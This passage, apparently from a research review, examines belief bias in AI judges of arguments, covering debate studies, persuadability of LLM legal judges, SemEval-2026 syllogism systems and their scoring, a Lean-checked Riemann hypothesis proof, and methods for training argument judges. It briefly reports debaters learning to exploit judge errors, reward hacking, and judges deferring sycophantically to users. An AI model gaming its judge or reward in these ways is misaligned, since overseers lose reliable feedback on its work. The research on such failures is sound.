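In a second set of debates, each model had to argue both sides of every question. All four won more often when they defended the side they believed. The paper presents this as support for the original hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But as mentioned earlier, when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, it more often rated the ones that went against the debater's own view as better.

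The paper suggests that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying seems to in people. Belief bias in the judge would explain both results more simply. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may already have agreed with the side the debaters believed. That side could then win even with worse arguments. Consistent with this, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating.

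The figures would be the same if one side of most questions had the better case, because the models would tend to believe that side and a fair judge would tend to choose it. Different models chose the winner and the better arguments, so differences between those models could also explain the contrast. Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for its own opinion before each debate would have helped to separate these explanations.

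Carro and colleagues summarise recent experiments that trained models through debate, with mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using debate to label answers for training helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of these results shows whether the gains extend to questions on which the judge starts with a firm false belief.

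### How far advocates sway a legal judge

Courts need judges who can be persuaded by a good argument but not simply led by a skilled advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models handle this tension, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 models or model settings acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates.

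Because each advocate argued both sides of the cases, an advocate should win half the time if its skill makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that result:

persuadability = |wins by advocate 1 − wins by advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If an advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

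A low score can reflect either independent judgment or an inability to tell good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but its apparent resistance to advocates was closer to randomness. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it was given only an argument against its first verdict, it reversed that verdict 82% of the time.

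Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a different weakness, which was probably deference to the user. With a small reasoning budget, it reversed 18% of its verdicts when given only the opposing argument in a fresh prompt. It reversed 66% when the prompt also included its earlier verdict and presented the same legal argument as the user's reply. Debate removes much of the pressure to defer, because the arguments come from two sides instead of a single user.

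These cases have no agreed right answers, so the study cannot show whether persuasion improved the verdicts. It does show that a judge can change its verdict easily without following the better argument, or resist changing it without considering either argument.

### The risk of a judge without beliefs

Training judges to ignore their prior beliefs, the obvious response to belief bias, could make them easier to mislead. A true belief can protect a judge from a fluent argument whose flaw the judge cannot find. For example, Zeno's contemporaries could reject his arguments that motion is impossible without finding the flaw, because they already believed that things move.

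Suppose a false argument is good enough to multiply the odds of its conclusion by 4. A judge who starts out 90% sure of the truth has odds of 9 to 1. The argument reduces them to 9 to 4, which leaves the judge 69% sure of the truth. A judge with no prior belief starts at even odds and ends up only 20% sure. If an equally strong argument supports the truth instead, the judge with no prior belief becomes 80% sure of it, while one who started 90% sure of the falsehood reaches only 31%. Prior beliefs reduce the effect of opposing arguments whether those arguments support the truth or a falsehood, so they are worth keeping only if they are right often enough.

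The COVID-19 experiment offers some evidence for this risk. Among people whose first answer was right, 41% of those with low confidence switched to the wrong answer after consultancy, compared with 27% of those with high confidence. After a debate, the figures were 12% and 13%. People with low confidence may also have known less about the subject, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of belief. But the results suggest that an opponent who answers a misleading argument can give judges some of the protection that a firm belief would.

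A judge that reported its beliefs separately from its verdict on the debate could keep this protection without leading the supervisor to count the same evidence twice.

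## Teaching validity on formal arguments, and handing it to a logic program

Belief bias can arise only from prior knowledge of an argument's subject. A developer can try to remove that influence by training a model on arguments that use invented words or letters in place of real terms. The developer can also have the model write out the argument's form and use an ordinary computer program, which has no information about the subject, to check its validity. In early 2026, teams in a public competition tried both approaches on the same syllogisms.

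### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is an annual set of competitions in language processing. For Task 11 of the 2026 edition, Marco Valentino, who also led the 2025 steering study, and four colleagues asked teams to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, however plausible it is. They released 960 English syllogisms for training, labeled for validity and plausibility. In one, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

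Two of the four subtasks used only English. The other two used twelve languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, although all the training data was in English. In the second and fourth subtasks, the organisers added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to identify the premises the conclusion depended on. The table below takes the number of entries from Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, and the top scores from Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Both papers describe systems that competed.

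| Subtask | Languages | Irrelevant premises | Entries | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | 35 | 100 (at least nine teams) |
| 2 | English | Yes | 14 | 100 (two teams) |
| 3 | Twelve | No | 13 | 100 (three teams) |
| 4 | Twelve | Yes | 15 | 97.2 (one team) |

The score combines accuracy with a total content effect, which has two parts. The intra-plausibility part is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible, so it mostly reflects response bias. The cross-plausibility part is the gap between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, which is closer to belief bias. Each part averages two gaps, and the total is the average of the two parts. Every gap counts as positive, whichever way it runs. A judge who goes entirely by plausibility therefore gets a total of 100, and one who calls every argument valid gets 50. With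 everything in percentage points, the score is

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

A system that makes one mistake on the 191 test syllogisms of subtask 1 scores about 57.7. Its overall accuracy is 99.48%, but its accuracy drops by 2.13 points in the cell with the mistake, which is one of four and holds about 47 syllogisms. Each cell is used to calculate two of the four gaps, so two gaps are 2.13 and two are zero. Their average, the total content effect, is 1.06, and the score is 99.48 ÷ (1 + ln 2.06).

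Two teams got exactly that score. A single mistake had lowered their scores by 42 points, because the formula counts it as a content effect even if it had nothing to do with plausibility. Another team made four mistakes but scored 95.8 and finished above both. Its content effect was only 0.02, so the mistakes must have fallen one in each cell.

Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect chance alone would produce. For a system with no bias, accuracy *a* (as a fraction) and *N* arguments in each cell, the expected total is about

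200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

An unbiased system with 98% accuracy should therefore show a content effect of about 2.3, enough to cut its score to less than half that of a perfect system. Their own system had 95.29% accuracy on subtask 1 and a content effect of 3.21. The formula predicts about 3.5 for an unbiased system of that accuracy, so there is no sign of bias, yet the system scored 39.08 and came 19th. In their simulations, only four submissions to subtask 1 had a content effect that chance could not easily explain. The ranking therefore separates perfect systems from imperfect ones, but is little help in identifying which imperfect ones were biased.

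### Training on words without meaning

Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, had already tried training models on premises about invented words. They gave models two premises and nine possible conclusions, one of which was "nothing follows". After the training, Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3 8B chose correctly almost every time, whether or not a conclusion followed, and their content effect disappeared.

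Putting similar material in the prompt did not work nearly as well. Five worked examples with invented words made the models better at finding conclusions that did follow, but left the bias in place. The models also kept avoiding the answer "nothing follows", even when all five examples had the same form as the question and so gave that answer.

The training covered all 64 possible pairs of premises, so the main test used new words but no new forms. When the researchers lengthened the arguments to three or four premises, the trained models' accuracy fell more steeply than the prompted models' did, though it stayed higher. The trained models had learned to ignore content in arguments like those in their training, but this ability only partly carried over to longer ones.

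In the competition, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real terms. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, for a score of 44.86. An unbiased system with that accuracy would average a content effect of about 3.1, so the test could not detect any remaining bias. Training this way was the most reliable method they tried. Others included better prompts, structured chains of thought and voting over repeated answers. On a different set of syllogisms, steering had brought a Qwen2.5 model of the same size to 97% accuracy.

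Li and colleagues also report a perfect result from combining their model with a larger, stronger commercial one, which had made a single mistake that their model corrected. The accuracies imply that their own model made seven mistakes, so the two models disagreed on eight arguments. To get all eight right, the combination had to follow their model on one and the commercial model on the other seven. Unless Li and colleagues fixed a rule for choosing between the models before they saw the answers, the perfect result shows only that at least one model was right on every argument.

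Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used much smaller networks that can classify text but not write it. A program generated their training data from all 256 forms of syllogism, filling them with related nouns, unrelated nouns or meaningless symbols. They also changed the training objective, because ordinary training minimises the average error, and a model can do well on average while failing on one group of examples, such as valid arguments with implausible conclusions. Their method sorts the examples into groups and, after each step, multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss measures the current error on that group and η sets how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.9 and 0.1, then with η = 1 the group with the higher loss has 69% of the total weight after one step.

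A second term penalises differences in the model's confidence between the four cells. As the paper writes it, half of this penalty compares valid arguments with invalid ones. A good judge should be more confident that an argument is valid when it is, so the penalty only makes sense if "confidence" means confidence in the correct answer. A third term rewards giving the same answer to a plainly worded argument and an elaborate version of it.

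The system scored 100 on the first three subtasks, but the special losses explain only part of this result. On subtask 1, ordinary training on the generated data also scored 100. On subtask 2, ordinary training led to two mistakes in 190 arguments, the first two loss terms together to four, and all three terms to one. A larger network made none. Differences of one to three arguments are too small to show which loss is better. The evidence is stronger on subtask 3, where adding the confidence penalty raised accuracy from 91% to 99% and cut the content effect from 8.3 to 1.0. On subtask 4, which combined irrelevant premises with many languages, no version exceeded 89%.

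Training on logical notation helps less than one might expect. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained a model with under a billion parameters on several notations, with no logic program to do the reasoning. Trained on plain English, it was right 90% of the time. Trained only on first-order logic, the standard notation for statements about "all" and "some", it was right 61% of the time and had a content effect of 31. Their best score, 27.80, came from a model given both English and first-order logic after training on another logic dataset. A version of that model given only English got five more arguments right but scored slightly lower, 27.74, because of the scoring formula.

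### Letting a program decide

Kartáč and colleagues, at Charles University in Prague, used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to rewrite each statement in first-order logic, then used Prover9, an automated theorem prover, to try to derive the conclusion from the premises. They tested variations on 500 of the training syllogisms.

| What produced the verdict | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|
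| The model, reading the English | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| The model, reading the argument in logical notation | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| The prover, after translation straight into its own syntax | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| The prover, after translation into LaTeX, whole argument at once | 95.8% | 2.1 |
| The prover, after translation into LaTeX, one statement at a time | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The second row is the most informative. The model could translate the arguments well enough for the prover to be right 96% of the time, but it could not judge the translations itself, and did worse with them than with plain English. So for a model of this size, rewriting an argument formally did not remove the difficulty. The gain came from having something else do the inference. (LaTeX, a typesetting language that mathematicians use, helped because models have seen a great deal of it. When the model wrote in Prover9's syntax, 18%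 of its formulas contained errors.)

The last two rows concern belief bias. Kartáč and colleagues had the model translate one statement at a time so that the content of the whole argument would not influence it. This made no difference, which suggests that the model was not distorting the premises to fit the conclusion.

Muhamad and colleagues used an even simpler program. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument with letters for terms, such as "All B are A", and a short script looked up the result in a table of the 24 valid forms. This method was right on every argument in subtask 1, while Gemini on its own was right on 98.4%. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, combined a language model with a table of the 24 forms and also scored 100.

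FregeLogic has five combinations of model and prompt vote on each syllogism, and it consults a logic program only when they split three to two. The program, Z3, tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and its result replaces the vote. This happened on 76 of the 960 training syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* reports that Z3 overruled the majority 30 times, 19 times correctly, which raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%. The paper also says Z3 reduced the content effect by 16%, from 3.39 to 2.85. But an unbiased system tested on the same number of arguments would average about 4, so neither figure is evidence of a bias that Z3 could have reduced.

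In *Thinking in Schemas*, Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) describe a method called Boethius, in which the same language model works out the logical form from the premises, then applies that form to the actual argument and gives a verdict. They report higher accuracy and a much smaller content effect than existing methods, both for large models that only received examples in the prompt and for smaller ones trained on such reasoning. A reader can inspect both stages, which is an advantage over seeing only a verdict. But the model's verdict may not follow from the form it worked out, whereas a prover uses only the formula.

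### Humans made of glass

One syllogism in the competition has the premises that there are no humans that are not made of glass and that everything made of glass is indestructible. It concludes that some indestructible things are humans. The argument is valid, though every statement in it is absurd. A system like FregeLogic should process it in three steps.

1. The model finds the three terms: humans, things made of glass and indestructible things.
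2. It puts each statement into a standard form. "There are no humans that are not made of glass" becomes "All humans are made of glass", and the other two become "All things made of glass are indestructible" and "Some indestructible things are humans". Following Aristotle, the system also assumes that humans and glass things exist.
3. Z3 looks for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. There is at least one human, who must be made of glass and therefore indestructible, so some indestructible thing is a human. No such situation exists, and the argument is valid.

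The actual system went wrong at the second step. The model seems to have read the first premise as "No humans are made of glass". With that premise, the argument fails in some situations, such as a world containing an indestructible vase and a fragile human, so Z3 correctly judged the argument it received to be "invalid".

The mistake replaced an absurd premise with a true one, as we would expect if the model's beliefs had influenced its reading. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* attributes the mistake to the double negative. A single case can't settle which explanation is right, but replacing "humans" with "windows" would help, because it would make the premise plausible while keeping the double negative. If the model misread only the version about humans, belief would be the better explanation.

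The overall figures suggest that the double negative and similar wording problems caused the errors. When Z3 decided every case, the system accepted 50.5% of the valid arguments with plausible content and 53.9% of those with implausible content. If the model had been rewriting absurd premises to make them sensible, the second figure should have been clearly lower. The system rejected about 98% of invalid arguments, and 97% of those with implausible content, so plausibility made little difference there either. This version had a content effect of 26 by the competition's measure, but nearly all of it came from the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, since a copying error usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid.

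Z3's errors give a weak hint in the other direction. All 11 of its wrong decisions to overrule the majority rejected valid arguments, and 8 of those arguments had implausible content. If plausibility made no difference, 8 or more of the 11 would still have implausible content about one time in nine. *Immediate Inference* (2026) found that even leading models handle quantifiers and negation inconsistently when they draw a conclusion from a single statement, so ordinary misreadings are common.

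Misreading can also make an invalid argument appear valid. Kartáč and colleagues' system accepted an argument with the premises that every ocean is a body of water and that any sea is part of an ocean, and the conclusion that all seas are bodies of water. The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow, because a part of a body of water need not be one itself. To derive it, the prover must have received something like "all seas are oceans". The model may have been influenced by belief in the conclusion, or it may just have been following the instruction to keep its formulas simple.

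A worked example in Muhamad and colleagues' paper contains a worse error. The original premises are that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and that any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline, and the conclusion is that all cats are animals. The "normalised" version has the premises that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, and concludes that all cats are felines. It keeps only familiar facts about cats and changes the conclusion. Both versions are invalid, so the table gives the right verdict, but for a different argument from the original. The error may have been made in writing the paper rather than by the model, but a test that scores only the verdict would miss it either way.

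A model's beliefs can affect its verdict even after it has finished a proof. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) describes LogicGuide, a tool that restricts a model to valid steps as it reasons. LogicGuide greatly reduced content effects, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still sometimes called a conclusion nonsensical after deriving it correctly. A developer can avoid this by taking the verdict directly from the logic program.

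### What a perfect score by lookup measures

In the systems that use a table, the list of 24 valid forms contains all the logic. The language model only has to recognise that sentences like "every single puppy is a kitten" have the form "all A are B". This is useful, and harder than it looks in twelve languages, but it isn't evidence that the model can tell whether a conclusion follows.

The table can also be wrong about validity while agreeing with the answer key. Muhamad and colleagues give an example of what they call plausibility bias in Gemini, but Gemini was right. It accepted the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes from the premises that no bikes are cars and that every bike is a vehicle. The competition assumes that the things under discussion exist, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The answer key counts this as invalid because "bikes" appears in all three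 statements, so the argument is not a proper syllogism.

Kartáč and colleagues lost marks on a similar argument about birds because their prover accepted it. They attribute six of their system's ten errors in a later run on the test set to such differences of convention, and four to faulty translations. Ten of its 21 errors on the training syllogisms were mistakes in the labels. In one, the premises were that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, and the organisers had wrongly marked "there are no birds that are not flightless" as not following. A system that learns from the labels can pick up these conventions and mistakes, but a prover can't, so the last few points on this test may depend more on matching the answer key than on logic.

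Translation between languages caused another failure. An English syllogism moves from "not every dog is a poodle" and "every dog is a canine" to "some canines are not poodles". The French version uses *chien* for both "dog" and "canine", so its conclusion restates the first premise. The argument is still valid, but the lookup system rejected it because it found two terms instead of three. Muhamad and colleagues avoided such errors by having the model put the argument's structure into English first.

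Most reasoning doesn't fit the table. "Every horse is an animal" implies that every horse's head is an animal's head, but no syllogism can express that step. A first-order prover can handle it, along with endlessly many other forms, so provers are a better basis for judging real arguments. Someone still has to supply the premises, including the ones a writer left out, and specify what each one means. People usually disagree about these things in open-ended arguments, whereas the competition's syllogisms state every premise outright.

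### The Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check every step of some mathematical arguments that are far too complex for a truth table. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero has real part ½, except the known zeros at the negative even numbers.

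The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

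Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but neither fact helped to judge the proof. As with the olympiad proofs, every attempt ended with the same statement, so nobody could use the conclusion to tell the correct proof from the many faulty ones before it. Nor could anyone have checked the first version by reading it, because at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, that would take one person almost 24 years. Lean's rules do not depend on what mathematicians believe, so it would have checked a proof of something nobody expected in the same way.

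Alpöge's argument also left much less room for misreading than the syllogism systems do. Those systems translate every premise from English, and a single mistranslation can change the verdict. Alpöge's whole argument was already in Lean, so people only had to check that the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses matched the mathematics they had in mind.

That comparison matters because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Textbooks usually introduce the zeta function as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1. The function has no zeros in that region, so a theorem that every zero there has real part ½ would be vacuously true and easy to prove.

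Using the same sum everywhere would cause the opposite problem by making the hypothesis false. Mathlib gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so this definition would create false zeros throughout the rest of the plane. Mathematicians would probably notice this mistake because no proof would go through, so it is less dangerous than the empty theorem, whose proof would pass.

People also have to check that a proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list, and that the checking program works, which is a reason to run independent checkers. But belief is most likely to mislead them when they read the formal statement. Someone who expects to see the Riemann hypothesis may mistake a similar formula for it. One safeguard is to use the formal statement to prove known consequences of the hypothesis in Lean, since a trivially true version would be too weak to imply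 them.

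## Training and testing judges of informal arguments

Lean can check a proof because every step follows a fixed rule, but no program can check an argument about abortion or utilitarianism this way. Improving a model's judgement of such arguments therefore requires another source of feedback. Researchers have tried expert ratings, formal reconstructions of arguments and a model's own preferences. All of these changed how models judge, but none of the studies measured whether the models became less biased towards conclusions they already accepted.

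### Learning from expert ratings

In 2026, the LMCA team used its expert-rated objections, described earlier, to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge that rates an objection without reasoning first (*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*). The experts had supplied scores but few explanations, so the model had no written reasoning to imitate.

The model is prompted to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning first. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so the same objection always gets the same rating. Before training, Qwen's error in ranking objections was slightly higher without written reasoning (0.108) than with it (0.100). The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.050 with it.

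Training only the average would leave a loophole. A model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9, and get full credit for matching an expert score in the middle of the scale. The team instead trained the probabilities to match a bell curve around the expert's score:

target for digit k ∝ exp(−(k − m)² ÷ 2s²)

Here m is the expert's score on the digit scale and s sets the width of the curve. If m is 6 and s is 1, for example, the target gives 40% to the digit 6, 24% each to 5 and 7, and 5% each to 4 and 8. A model that favours 7 is then penalised much less than one that favours 1, which is sensible because the experts' scores are uncertain.

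The team divided the data into training and test sets in five ways. Training reduced the error every time and closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Opus 4.8. Most of the gain came from recognising bad objections. In one test set, the expert had scored 58 model-written objections and 42 human-written ones at 0.1 or less. The untrained model scored 29% of the model-written objections and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or more. After training, it scored none of them that high.

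The untrained model may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning. It may also have faced unusually deceptive examples, because many of the model-written objections in LMCA were chosen for having divided or fooled AI judges. The gain did not shrink when the team reworded the objections, which suggests that training did more than teach Qwen to distrust a certain style. The results in Mandarin were less clear, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. A follow-up on one division suggests that longer training may solve this.

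| Ranking error | Untrained | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Rewording or translating arguments can show that a judge does not depend on style, but it can't show that the judge ignores the conclusion, which stays the same. A judge that rated every objection to utilitarianism highly would still do so if the objections were translated into Mandarin. Whole topics also don't seem to have been held out of training for the test sets, so the model may have improved partly by learning the expert's opinions.

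The team hopes to use judges like this one to reward other models for good reasoning, and expects those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A preference for certain conclusions would be easy to exploit.

### Making hidden premises explicit

Philosophy teachers often have students write out an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, before judging it. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) automated this exercise with a four-step system and used the results as training data.

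1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. It rewrites the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding any premises the writer left out.
3. It translates the list into first-order logic. A solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion, and removes any premise that no proof needs.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English and compares them with the original, checking that nothing important is missing, wrong or superfluous.

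If the solver or the comparison finds a problem, the model tries again. Ryu and colleagues ran the system on 3,175 arguments from newspapers, debating handbooks and language models. The average argument had 269 words and about eight premises, 41% of them unstated. In a quality test, the solver accepted all the system's reconstructions, mostly because the system keeps revising until the solver accepts. The rate was 59% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reconstructions in one attempt and 81% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

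Most everyday arguments are not valid as written. To make them valid, the system adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For example, "My neighbour's dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" becomes valid with the extra premise "If my neighbour's dog bit me, then all dogs are vicious."

The argument now depends entirely on the added premise, which is a problem for anyone trying to judge how well an argument supports its conclusion separately from whether they agree with it. In first-order logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so anyone who already believes that all dogs are vicious has to accept the added premise, and with it a terrible argument. A judge should instead say how much the bite would raise the probability that all dogs are vicious, which is hardly at all.

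Training on the reconstructions did help with other tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on them before training it on each of seven tests of reasoning about arguments. It scored 62.9 on arguments about civil procedure, up from 54.7 when trained on that test alone. Training first on the original arguments, without the reconstructions, gave about three of those eight points. On four of the seven tests, the reconstructions added less than one point. A version of Qwen3-4B already trained to follow instructions improved on five tests, but its civil procedure score fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

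None of these tests compares arguments the model agrees with to arguments it rejects. Ryu and colleagues also left the 297 deliberately fallacious arguments out of the training, because including such arguments lowered the scores. They attribute the lower scores to the tests, which contain few fallacies. But a judge has to recognise bad arguments, and the model was trained mainly on arguments it could reconstruct as valid.

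### Assumptions that people do not share

Hidden premises often state a value or definition that some people accept and others reject. In *TruthSplit*, Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026) present a tool that analyses an argument from six political worldviews, including libertarian, communist and religious-conservative. The tool examines what they call "conditional validity", meaning that a conclusion may be valid given one set of values and definitions but not another.

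Strictly speaking, an argument that depends on an unstated libertarian assumption is invalid until someone adds the assumption as a premise. Adding it makes the argument valid and helps to handle disagreement, because people who reject the premise can still agree about what follows from it.

TruthSplit only partly works this way. One of its examples is the argument that a universal basic income would reduce poverty because it provides a financial safety net. The tool checks whether the premise supports the claim, then whether the claim fits each worldview's principles, and then how far the worldviews agree. It finds that a basic income fits the social democrats' commitment to collective welfare but conflicts with the libertarians' view of property rights.

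The check against a worldview's principles ignores the argument's premises, so it measures whether someone with that worldview would agree with the claim. A hopeless argument for a claim that libertarians like would still pass. To test validity relative to libertarian assumptions, the tool would have to add the libertarian principles to the argument's premises and check whether the claim follows from them together.

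The accuracy of the analyses is also unclear. Three philosophy students and 52 other people rated how usable and understandable the tool was, but Stieger and colleagues left testing the correctness of its reasoning to future work. The students' views of what matters in each worldview correlated at only 0.33 with the tool's profiles.

Stating the assumptions could still help human raters. One position in LMCA is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. An objection to it relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Cooper and colleagues were unsure whether to mark the objection down for well-known problems with that view. They could have avoided this by giving two ratings, one for how strong the objection is if the view is right and another for how plausible the view is.

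### Rewarding the arguments a model prefers

Training a model on its own judgements of its arguments is cheaper than paying experts to rate them. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma 4 model. They took 156 moral dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties in each dilemma. Given a dilemma and an ethical theory to argue from, such as utilitarianism, the model wrote eight arguments at a time. It then compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgements, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. Training rewarded the arguments it preferred.

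| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Preference between two arguments changes with their order | 29.9% | 38.5% |

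After training, the model was more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. But it was no better at resisting the influence of the person telling the story, accepted users' assumptions more often, and was slightly worse at interpreting fables. The most important result for developers who want a judge is that when the model compared arguments written by people, their order affected its preferences more than before training (last row). Its greater consistency in giving verdicts did not carry over to judging arguments.

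Consistency did not lead to validity because nothing in the training checked whether a verdict was right. The logic program confirmed that two duties conflicted but did not determine which should take priority. The reward depended on the model's own preferences in arguments, which favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Consistency is also easy to achieve without good judgement, since a human judge who always sided with the plaintiff would give the same verdict whichever lawyer spoke first.

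De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied. They did not test this directly, but another of their results is consistent with it. Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 2.1% and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. The study used only one small model and ran each version of the training once, but two variations on the method also made verdicts more stable without making them better.

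### Keeping the verdict when the user's view changes

Consistency training trains a model to give the same answer when something irrelevant in the prompt changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues used it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) to stop models from adopting users' mistaken opinions. They saved a model's answer to a question, then added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong answer and trained the model to give the saved answer anyway. A second version trained the model's internal activations to match those from the prompt without the remark.

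With the first method, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2%. On a general exam, Gemma's accuracy rose slightly and Gemini's did not fall much. Using answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, worked worse and cut Gemini's exam score from 90% to 66%.

The same method would suit a judge of arguments. A developer would record its rating of an argument, add the user's opinion of the conclusion to the prompt, and train it to repeat the rating. The opinions should come in several forms, because Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when both sides appeared together. Casual remarks also swayed the models more than formal critiques did. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces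 Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to resist suggested answers and tested it on other influences, such as reasoning that supports a wrong answer.

This training cannot remove the judge's bias, because the judge's own scores are the training targets. If the judge gives a circular argument 0.9 because it is biased towards the conclusion, consistency training would teach it to keep giving 0.9 whatever the user thinks. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes good behaviour more robust but does not teach good behaviour that the model lacks.

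To address the effect of the judge's own beliefs, the training pairs would have to differ in how appealing the conclusion is to the judge. The closest existing methods vary other things. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a judge for staying consistent across evaluation settings. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) equalises the expected rewards for pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. It also labels about 2,500 pairs by whether the detail should affect the answer. For example, a patient's age should affect the answer to some medical questions.

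A judge of arguments would need labels like these. If a developer rewarded equal ratings for every pair of opposing arguments, the judge would learn to assume that both sides of every question have equally good reasons. It could also earn the full reward by rating everything 0.5. Adding pairs that differ only in quality would prevent this. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes similar training pairs, which keep the question and the criterion fixed and change only the response, so that the correct label flips.

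### How a biased judge can pass these checks

Suppose a judge rates many arguments from 0 to 1. Half have a planted flaw, and the judge agrees with half of the conclusions. Its mean ratings are as follows.

| | Judge agrees with the conclusion | Judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Good argument** | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| **Flawed argument** | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Quality sensitivity is the average difference between good and flawed arguments with the judge's agreement held fixed:

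½ [(0.85 − 0.65) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.25

Agreement bias is the average difference between agreeable and disagreeable conclusions with quality held fixed:

½ [(0.85 − 0.60) + (0.65 − 0.30)] = 0.30

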